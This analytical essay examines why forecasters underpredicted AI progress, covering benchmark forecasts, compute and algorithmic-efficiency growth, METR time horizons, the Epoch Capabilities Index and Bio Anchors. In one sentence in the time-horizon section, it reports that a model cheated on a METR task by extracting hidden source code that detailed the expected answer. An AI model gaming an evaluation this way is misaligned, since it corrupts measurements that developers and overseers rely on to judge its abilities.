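# Will the Conditions That Made Forecasters Underpredict AI Progress Persist?

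## Past underprediction and the inputs that drive AI progress

Since about 2021, many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) progress have been too low. Paid forecasters, machine-learning researchers and expert panels predicted what scores models would achieve or when they would reach certain milestones, and models got there sooner, in some cases by years. A common explanation is that the inputs to AI development (computing power, money, data and better methods) grew unusually fast in those years, and people who didn't expect that growth underestimated its results. If so, the errors should shrink once the growth slows. Whether they do depends on how long the growth can last and what, if anything, could replace it.

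### Misses and bias

An underprediction is a forecast that gives a lower value or a later date than the actual one. Bias is the average signed error (the outcome minus the forecast) over many forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster expects models to score 50% on each of four tests, and the scores turn out to be 60, 40, 55 and 45. Two of the forecasts were underpredictions, but the errors of +10, −10, +5 and −5 average to zero, so the forecaster has no bias. An unbiased forecaster can still be inaccurate, because large misses in opposite directions can cancel out. If the second score had been 65 instead of 40, the average error would have been +6.25 points, which is a bias towards underprediction even though one forecast was still too high.

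### The forecasting record

Much of the early evidence comes from a contest that machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in August 2021 from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. The contest's best-known questions were about MATH, a set of high-school competition problems that Steinhardt's group had released, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects.

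The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) followed in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October, including experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters", generalists with proven track records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities both groups had assigned to AI results that later occurred, including high scores on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

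The most recent case comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a question about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems.

The percentages in the Hypermind and LEAP rows below are test scores. Those in the XPT rows are probabilities, with the superforecasters' listed first and the experts' second. The forecasters in the 2021 and 2022 rows made their predictions before ChatGPT came out.

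| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | Aug–Sep 2021 (history) | Best MATH score by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind | Aug–Sep 2021 (history) | Best MMLU score by June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| XPT | June–Oct 2022 (history) | Chance of the MATH score that models reached | 9.3% / 21.4% | Happened |
| XPT | June–Oct 2022 (history) | Chance of the MMLU score that models reached | 7.2% / 25% | Happened |
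| XPT | June–Oct 2022 (history) | Chance of the QuALITY score that models reached | 20.1% / 43.5% | Happened |
| XPT | June–Oct 2022 (history) | Chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% / 8.6% | Happened, July 2025 |
| LEAP experts (median) | Nov–Dec 2025 | Best LiveCodeBench Pro Hard score in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |

A well-known case of underprediction is the MATH benchmark. When the forecasting contest opened, the best model solved 6.9% of the problems. Forecasters expected about 52% by June 2025, but a model reached 50.3% in June 2022, roughly three years early. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals.

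Hypermind also asked about two other benchmarks, which get less attention. On a video-recognition test, the best model scored 75.3% against a forecast of 73.0%. On a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures, the best score was 66.6% against a forecast of 70.4%, so forecasters were too optimistic. Across all four benchmarks, forecasters underpredicted on average, mostly because of MATH. The four signed errors are +37.6, +10.4, +2.3 and −3.8 points, which average +11.6, or +3.0 without MATH.

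Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had just done a poor job, since the average payout was about $20 a question and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range people could enter. But he had also paid a well-regarded group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast with no such limit, and a score of 50% was at around the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt's own forecasts of July 2022 for June 2023 came close, with the MATH result at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, while Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

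One in ten events given a 10% chance should happen, so a forecaster who gives an event that chance has not made a mistake when it happens. On the four AI questions in the XPT, superforecasters gave what happened an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Multiplying the probabilities for each question, as if the questions were independent, gives about 3 in 100,000 for superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for experts. But the questions were not independent, because a general advance in language models lifted all four results, so the outcomes were probably closer to one large surprise than to four.

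These forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. For 2024, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

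Soon after the LEAP survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard set, the level that the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. The set held only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment under the institute's post. The experts' 14% forecast therefore amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A gap of three problems is weak evidence of bias by itself, though it is in the same direction as the older cases.

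Other, broader exercises include the AI Digest survey for 2025, which the research institute Epoch AI helped analyse; a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus; and Bio Anchors, a 2020 model of when transformative AI might arrive.

### Inputs to AI progress

An input is anything whose growth raises AI capability. Compute, short for computing power, is the easiest to count. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It grows so fast that researchers often measure its growth in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOM a year. Developers achieved this by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips, all funded by investment.

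Most training compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which the model processes text and, at each point, predicts what comes next. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. Over trillions of words, the model gains a broad command of language and a great deal of factual knowledge.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes afterwards. The model tries tasks, a scorer grades the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely, so the results depend on the scoring. Coding and mathematics suit RL because a computer can run a program or check the answer to an equation in moments, whereas it takes longer to find out whether a new research direction was a wise choice.

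Inference compute is the computing power a trained model uses when it answers or acts. It became a more important input with reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers can often get a better result from the same reasoning model by letting it work longer on a question.

Data and research labour are inputs too. Data includes text for pre-training and gradable tasks for RL. Research labour is the work people do, with growing help from AI systems, to find better methods.

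Better methods show up as algorithmic efficiency: how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If last year's method took 100 units of compute to reach some score and this year's takes 25, efficiency has risen fourfold. Effective compute combines this gain with the raw amount:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

Suppose a developer uses 5 times as much training compute as a year ago, and methods have become 3 times as efficient (the 3 is only for illustration). Effective compute has then grown by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15. In orders of magnitude, the two gains add: 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18. If the yearly growth factor for compute later halved to 2.5 and methods kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would still grow by a factor of 7.5 a year, or 0.88 orders of magnitude. The formula assumes that a better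 method saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a huge one, and it leaves out inference compute.

### The time horizon

Once every leading model scores 95% on a benchmark, that benchmark can't register much further progress. Tracking capabilities over several years therefore requires a measure that covers a wider range of ability.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, in the time that a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. METR runs each model on more than a hundred software tasks for which it has measured or estimated human completion times. It then fits a falling S-shaped curve, which in simplified form is:

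P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter. With β at 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours. Both horizons measure human time, and the model may spend much less time on a task.

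In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its task suite and put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at 196 days over the full series, which starts in 2019. The recent doubling time is shorter, about four months. In March, Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, METR had often guessed rather than measured how long people needed for those, and the best models were close to solving every task in the suite.

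Under these conditions, small decisions by the analyst matter a lot. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. In June, METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

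The 12-hour figure no longer describes the frontier. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks, on which some capabilities continue to improve exponentially. Models lag on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

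AI agents also do worse on paid work than on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, well short of what Opus 4.6 had managed on METR's tasks in the spring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes from figures like these that the horizon charts badly mislead, since benchmark designers favour tidy tasks that a machine can grade. He has a good case that the charts overstate what agents can do in paid work, but OpenAI's figures also show improvement, with the two success rates up from only 23% and 13% in March. A horizon in hours is best read as a measure of progress on well-specified software work, not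 as the length of job that a company can hand over.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The second measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), combines a much wider set of benchmarks into a single scale. Not all models are tested on the same benchmarks, so a plain average would understate the capability of a model tested only on hard ones. Epoch AI instead uses a statistical model to estimate benchmark difficulty and AI capability together. This puts old and new models on the same scale even if they have few benchmarks in common.

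Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Fable 5.2. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, the five-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 equals about four months of progress. Fable 5.2 is above the trend, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is one data point.

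An ECI point has no meaning outside the scale. A score of 174 does not show what a model can do in an office or a laboratory, and the time horizon, though noisy, is more useful for that. The index also depends on which benchmarks exist, and because people mostly build benchmarks from questions with checkable answers, it too measures little about judgment. Small gaps between scores deserve little weight. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI now calculates the index with a method that gives better-justified uncertainty ranges and allows direct comparisons between two models. By that method, GPT-6 Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

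## The argument that underprediction will fade

The argument that forecasters' errors will shrink once input growth slows, or the fading argument for short, has five premises:

1. Past underprediction came from inputs growing faster than forecasters assumed.
2. Those inputs will slow.
3. Slower inputs mean slower capability gains.
4. No new input takes their place.
5. Forecasters have not already raised their expectations.

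The conclusion is that the bias will shrink towards zero. Premises 2, 3 and 4 together amount to a prediction that AI progress will slow. The other two concern why forecasters were wrong before and what they expect now. Someone can therefore accept that progress will slow and still doubt that the bias will disappear.

### Two ways for the bias to end

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. He found no overall bias, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers.

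A Metaculus employee asked him how likely the site was to underestimate benchmark progress again. He was about 80% confident that it had done so up to then, but said it might stop if forecasters had learned from the experience and become more bullish, or if AI progress slowed down. He wouldn't bet on a slowdown, but he expected that forecasters had already learned something, and said that he certainly had.

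Forecasters could stop underpredicting AI progress if they learn to raise their forecasts or if progress slows. Either change could be enough to remove the bias, but both together could make forecasts too high. The argument that underprediction will fade relies only on a slowdown, so it needs premise 5.

The result on computing power is weak evidence about training compute. It seems to conflict with premise 1, because forecasters expected too much growth in an input that had supposedly taken them by surprise. However, Prieto points out that one of the measures was the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Some of the top machines had no graphics processors, the chips that AI developers depend on.

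### Actual and assumed growth

Fast growth doesn't produce bias if forecasters expect it. In July, podcast host Rob Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* and sorted it by whether it had surprised him. The time horizon was doubling every four months, which he found impressive but had expected. Only the revenue of AI companies gave him a reason to change his forecasts, because it had grown faster than he, or almost anyone, had anticipated.

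A simple model makes the point exact. Suppose a forecaster knows today's effective compute and assumes that it will grow by a fixed factor each year. The actual amount will then differ from the forecast by:

gap = (actual yearly growth ÷ assumed yearly growth)^years

When the two growth rates are equal, the gap is 1 and the forecast is right, whether growth is 2x a year or 100x.

Now suppose effective compute grows 10x a year and forecasters assume 4x. After three years it has grown 1,000-fold, but they expected 64-fold, so their forecast is too low by a factor of about 16. Growth then falls to 4x a year, and the forecasters make new three-year forecasts from the level compute has reached. The last three rows of the table give the results for three assumptions. The final column converts each gap into an error on an imaginary test where every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points.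 A positive error is an underprediction.

| Actual growth per year | Assumed growth per year | Actual growth over three years | Forecast growth over three years | Gap | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 4x | 1,000x | 64x | 16x too low | +12 |
| 4x | 4x | 64x | 64x | None | 0 |
| 4x | 10x | 64x | 1,000x | 16x too high | −12 |
| 4x | 2x | 64x | 8x | 8x too low | +9 |

The bias disappears only for forecasters who still assume 4x. Those who had raised their assumption to the old rate of 10x now overpredict by as much as they once underpredicted. Those who correctly expected growth to slow, but thought it would fall to 2x, still underpredict by 8x.

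Premise 5 excludes forecasters who have raised their growth assumptions to 10x but, as worded, not those who have lowered them to 2x. The fading argument therefore needs a stronger premise, that assumptions stay about where they were and actual growth falls to about that level. If growth fell only to 6x, forecasts that assumed 4x would still be too low by a factor of 3.4 after three years.

The numbers in the example are round but realistic. Training compute has grown about 5x a year, so even a twofold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would make effective compute grow 10x a year. For the slower rate, the post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* estimates that if AI investment stopped rising as a share of the economy, better algorithms would still contribute about 3x a year and better hardware 1.4x, for a combined 4.2x. The hardware figure fits the past decade, when, according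 to Wiblin, the price of a given amount of compute fell by about 30% a year. But it may be too high for now. Wiblin also reports that the rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by 50% since December.

Real forecasters have made mistakes like those in the last two rows. In early 2025 five researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI matches or surpasses people at a wide range of cognitive tasks by 2027. When they checked it in February 2026, progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the pace they had expected, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). They overpredicted progress while many other forecasters were still underpredicting it, and there was no clear slowdown in the inputs.

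In *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) expected growth in capital spending, one input to AI progress, to slow. Spending by five big technology companies was on track to rise from $241 billion in 2024 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Lee expected a smaller increase in 2026, though he put 75% on a total above $500 billion. After the first quarter's results, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that four of the five planned to spend about $725 billion combined. That would be a much larger increase in dollars than the year before.

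### When forecasters misjudge what inputs buy

In the model, forecasters know exactly how many points a tenfold increase in effective compute will add. In practice, they might predict the inputs perfectly and still get capabilities wrong.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points to a score, but forecasters think it adds only 10. If they correctly expect effective compute to grow 10x a year, their forecast for three years ahead will be 15 points too low. If they correctly expect it to grow 4x a year, their forecast will be about 9 points too low. Slower growth shrinks this kind of error but removes it only if growth stops.

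Premise 1 therefore matters a great deal, because a slowdown to the assumed rate would end underprediction only if it came mostly from misjudging inputs. If forecasters mostly misjudged what those inputs could do, a slowdown would reduce underprediction, but they would have to correct the rest themselves.

### Forecasts made before the slowdown

Even if all five premises hold, old forecasts will remain too low. A forecaster who assumes that effective compute will grow 4x a year would predict 4,096-fold growth over six years. If it instead grows 10x a year for the first three years and 4x a year for the next three, it will grow 64,000-fold, and the forecast will be too low by a factor of about 16. The forecast would already be too low by that factor after three years, and being right about the growth rate for the next three wouldn't close the gap.

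Growing 16-fold takes two years at 4x a year, so the same error means that every milestone in the second half arrives about two years earlier than the forecaster expected. The six-year forecast would have come true only if growth in the last three years had dropped to 1.6x a year, far below what the forecaster assumed.

A forecaster can avoid this problem by starting again from the current level, but a forecast made in 2022 for 2030 can't be revised. Researchers who averaged the errors on all questions that resolved after a slowdown would mix old forecasts with new ones, so they might find continued underprediction even if every new forecast was unbiased. A fair test of the fading argument would use only forecasts made after growth had slowed.

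### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is a purely statistical reason to expect smaller errors in future, and it is easy to confuse with the argument that underprediction will fade. An extreme result is usually due partly to luck, and luck tends not to repeat, so the next result is likely to be closer to the average even if the underlying conditions have not changed.

The MATH forecast is a good candidate for regression to the mean, since it missed by far more than Hypermind's other three. If the same forecasters had answered new questions under the same conditions, their typical error would probably have been much smaller. But it would shrink only towards their average error, and there is no reason for that average to be zero. Forecasters who are 10 points too low on average would still be about 10 points too low on a typical new question.

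If the fading argument is right, the average error will fall only once growth in inputs slows. Regression to the mean needs no slowdown and can appear in the next set of questions. Researchers could tell the two apart by following a complete set of questions, rather than only those with famous misses, and comparing periods of fast and slow input growth. If the average error on that set fell while inputs were still growing at the old rate, a slowdown couldn't be the reason, and learning by forecasters would be the more likely explanation.

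Growth rates can also regress toward the mean. If chance contributed to a few years of exceptional growth, the following years will probably be more ordinary. But people who expect growth in AI's inputs to slow mostly expect it because of particular constraints, such as a shortage of data or chips.

### Who expects limits, and who doesn't

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report, by a panel of 12 under Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, came out on 10 November 2026. The panel credits the main advances of the past five years to scaling, the use of ever more compute and data to build AI. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports the panel's conclusion that scaling is now running into constraints on both. *Stanford’s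 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the panel's view that new high-quality data is running short and compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel also finds that spending on data centres and chips has surpassed earlier investment booms, but that the benefits don't yet show up in companies' returns. If the benefits remain absent, investors may become less willing to pay for further growth.

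This supports premise 2, at least for data and training compute, but the panel's other conclusions fit the fading argument less well. The panel expects the next phase of AI to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Growth in these could make up for slower growth elsewhere, contrary to premise 4. The panel also writes that few people predicted where AI would be today, and if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise us just as much. That doesn't follow if forecasters learn, because a steady pace, however fast, surprises only people who still assume a slower one.

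The philosopher Toby Ord argues that further gains from reinforcement learning and inference are becoming very expensive. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he predicted perhaps a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

Wiblin expects the constraint to come a few years later. AI developers have expanded quickly partly by taking chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones, games consoles and computers. He argues that by 2030 they will be using too large a share of the world's chip and memory output for this to continue, and that capability gains will probably slow unless developers find something new. His argument is close to premises 2, 3 and 4 combined, and he acknowledges that premise 4 might fail. He also notes that people have repeatedly predicted since 2022 that AI was about to hit a wall, and have been wrong each time. Those failed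 predictions are a reason to be cautious about any date for a slowdown, though they don't refute the chip argument, which is more specific than most.

The AI Futures Project and Anthropic put more weight on the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. *AI 2027* describes a loop in which coding agents accelerate research and the research produces better agents, and Anthropic reports that Claude is already speeding up the company's work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that if the current trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 manage tasks that take a person weeks. If AI begins to supply much of the research labour, that labour could make up for slower growth in other inputs, such as chips and data. Forecasters who had allowed only for the slower growth would then underpredict again.

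The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, leaves open which of these views is right. It describes three paths as plausible up to 2030, according to BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*: progress could slow or plateau because of bottlenecks in data or energy, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research.

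## Which inputs past forecasters got wrong

Premise 1 of the fading argument is that past underprediction came from inputs growing faster than forecasters assumed. Most forecasts can't be used to test this because they give only a score or a date. For example, nobody asked Hypermind's forecasters how much compute or algorithmic progress they expected, so there is no way to tell which they got wrong when forecasting MATH scores. Bio Anchors is more useful because it gives a growth rate for each input, which others could later compare with the actual rate.

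### How Bio Anchors worked

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the forecast in 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*. She estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To do this, she had to estimate how much compute the training would take and how much a developer could buy.

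Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence. That computation can be counted in several ways, as Epoch AI points out in a summary of the model, and she used six. One was the computation a brain performs as a person grows up, and another was all the computation animal brains had performed over the course of evolution. She weighted these "biological anchors" and combined them. According to a 2022 critique, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, the result spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. Cotra spent most of her time on this part of the model, and relatively little on how quickly budgets would grow, compute would get cheaper and algorithms would improve.

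In simplified form, transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year when:

spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ compute required with 2020 methods

The left side is effective compute, so the date depends on how far effective compute has to grow and how fast. With Cotra's best guesses, the model gave a 46% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2050 (Hadshar 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*). Cotra's own median was 2050, and she moved it to 2040 in 2022.

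### Assumed and actual growth

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Bio Anchors that adds the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. John Crox checked Davidson's model against Epoch AI's data in 2025. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) applies Crox's comparison to both models. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, and that it grew 10.7x a year.

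The actual growth came from physical compute growing 3.6x a year and algorithmic efficiency growing 3.0x a year. (The forecast for effective compute was also 3.6x, but this is a coincidence.) Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of compute, but ignored the length of training runs, which also grew. Their largest error was on algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to rise by about 30% a year but which rose by 200%.

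Dividing the assumed 3.6x by 1.3x for algorithms leaves about 2.8x for physical compute. Alexander puts artificial general intelligence (AGI) about 12 orders of magnitude beyond 2020's models. We can use that distance in a simple calculation of how much each error matters.

| Growth rates | Physical compute per year | Algorithmic efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Years to grow by 12 OOM |
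|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 2.8x | 1.3x | 3.6x | 22 |
| Compute corrected | 3.6x | 1.3x | 4.7x | 18 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8x | 3.0x | 8.3x | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6x | 3.0x | 10.7x | 12 |

Correcting compute alone shortens the forecast by four years, and correcting algorithms alone shortens it by nine. The table assumes constant growth rates, but Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly later, which is one reason her median was more than 22 years after 2020.

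Ajeya Cotra's model gave only about an 8% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2030. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. Using a range of growth rates instead would have given early dates more weight.

Alexander reports that Davidson's model, with Epoch AI's numbers, gives AGI in 2030. But Crox had changed more than the growth rates. Faster growth alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute that full automation would need from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP, because he judged that AI in late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. In Davidson's model, then, the assumption about what compute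 can do mattered at least as much as the assumption about how fast it grows. (Crox also puts Davidson's assumed growth in effective compute at about 2.5x a year, so the 3.6x probably fits only Cotra.)

The 2.5% is a judgment that Crox himself finds hard to support with data. Forecasters have observed the errors in input growth, but they can't yet measure the error in the final date because none of these dates has arrived. A corrected model that agrees with what many people now expect isn't independent evidence that they are right.

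### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress was so low

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic trends. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of image classifiers and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off widespread interest in neural networks. A 2019 network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The required compute had therefore halved about every 16 months, so efficiency had grown 1.7x a year.

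Cotra then lowered the rate further, to a halving every 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor. She reasoned that researchers had been able to work directly on the image benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on transformative AI directly. Transformative AI might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her reasons were sensible, but the adjustment was in the wrong direction. On a logarithmic scale, it accounted for about 30% of the gap between 1.3x and 3.0x a year, and the rest came from her source.

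The source's rate was low partly because it measured image recognition, while most of the later growth in AI was in language. Hernandez and Brown also had some data on machine translation, where the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell 61-fold in three years, or about 4x a year. A second translation comparison gave a ninefold fall in one year. The 3.0x rate that Crox took from Epoch AI lies between the image and translation rates, so a forecaster in 2020 who gave the two equal weight would have done much better. However, both translation results end with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was an exceptional invention, so they are a poor guide to progress in a normal year.

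The method also misses the advances that first make a result possible, because it only measures how much the compute needed for that result falls afterward. Hernandez and Brown give the example of DQN, an early game-playing system. Scaling it up to match AlphaGo at the board game Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more, but nobody would run that experiment, so the data leave out this efficiency gain. They warned that 44x might strongly underestimate progress even in image classification.

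Alexander's alternative explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements, and that efficiency rises faster on hard tasks. Hernandez and Brown had worried about this and repeated the measurement at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network. The compute needed halved every 17 months, almost the same rate as for AlexNet. This doesn't refute Alexander, who relies on later research about harder tasks, but in the data Cotra had, difficulty made little difference and the choice of images over language made a larger one.

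Forecasters in 2020 also had a reason to concentrate on compute. Hernandez and Brown estimated that between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while algorithms became 25 times as efficient. In orders of magnitude, algorithms contributed about a fifth of the growth in effective compute. In Crox's comparison, they contribute nearly half. Some of that difference may arise because Hernandez and Brown's method tends to miss algorithmic progress, so it doesn't prove that algorithms became more important.

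### Benchmarks and compute on Metaculus

The Metaculus tournament provides a second test, because its forecasts were too low on benchmarks but too high on compute. Prieto measured this by checking where each true value fell within the range of outcomes forecasters predicted. If the forecasts were unbiased, a tenth of the true values should fall in the top tenth of the range, a tenth in the bottom tenth, and so on.

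In a regression, benchmarks differed from each of the other categories (compute, papers and economic indicators) with a p-value below 0.01, meaning a gap that large would be unlikely if the categories shared the same bias. The evidence is weaker for economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, because their confidence interval slightly overlapped with the one for benchmarks.

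Taken at face value, the results mean that forecasters underestimated either algorithms or what the inputs could achieve. But the compute result has weaknesses besides its reliance on the TOP500 list. Some questions were about graphics processor performance per dollar, and Prieto thinks the largest misses came from temporary jumps in chip prices, which he attributes to supply problems after COVID and demand from cryptocurrency miners. There were also fewer questions on compute than on benchmarks, so the benchmark result is more informative.

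Prieto also compared forecasts made less than a year ahead with those made about two years ahead, and found no strong evidence that the longer ones were less accurate. If a wrong growth rate had caused most of the errors, they should have compounded over time. This is a weak test, though, because accuracy was only slightly better than chance however far ahead the forecasts were made.

### Forecasters who underestimated spending

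Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament erred in the opposite direction from Cotra on training costs, according to Hadshar's comparison of their forecasts. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, while the superforecasters' median was $35 million for 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of the actual cost had passed $35 million by 2023 but was less than a tenth of Cotra's figure. Cotra and the superforecasters both underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy. The superforecasters did better than Cotra on algorithms, but they still expected the compute needed for image classification to halve only every 1.6 years, while Epoch AI's estimate from past data was nine months.

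Some forecasters in the tournament used outdated prices and unknowingly predicted that compute would cost more in the future than it already did. To forecast spending, many multiplied the current cost of a training run by a modest factor.

When Hadshar put the superforecasters' growth rates into Cotra's model, the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow slowly. The result fits premise 1 well, since investment grew faster than they expected.

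But the superforecasters' estimates of input growth explain only part of their scepticism. With their growth rates, Cotra's model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while they gave 3.75%. They evidently rejected other parts of the model, such as how much compute transformative AI would need. Nobody knows yet whether they were wrong, but if they were, slower growth in compute won't correct the mistake.

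### Four kinds of error

Some of these forecasters assumed the wrong growth rate for an input or left an input out. Others misjudged how much performance the inputs would produce. A few didn't extrapolate and relied on current or outdated levels.

| Case | What went wrong | Kind of error | Effect of slower compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors, algorithms | Assumed 1.3x a year, actual 3.0x | Wrong growth rate | None, unless algorithms slow too |
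| Bio Anchors, length of training runs | Not in the model | Input left out | Removes the error if runs stop getting longer |
| Davidson's model, compute for full automation | 10^36 FLOP, against Crox's 2×10^32 | Wrong link from inputs to performance (unconfirmed) | Requirement stays too high |
| Metaculus, benchmarks | Scores too low | Wrong link or wrong growth rate for algorithms | Unclear |
| 2022 superforecasters, largest training run | $35 million for 2024, exceeded by 2023 | Wrong growth rate | Shrinks the error if spending slows |
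| Some 2022 forecasters, price of compute | Future prices above current ones | No extrapolation | Shrinks the error if prices fall more slowly |
| Hypermind, MATH | 12.7% forecast, 50.3% actual | Unknown, since the forecasters gave no inputs | Unclear |

Inference compute could be added to the table as another omitted input. Alexander notes that time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, with the first reasoning models, and that Cotra had no measure of this. He thinks the effect was too small to matter on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude. It could still matter a great deal for a forecast of next year's benchmark scores.

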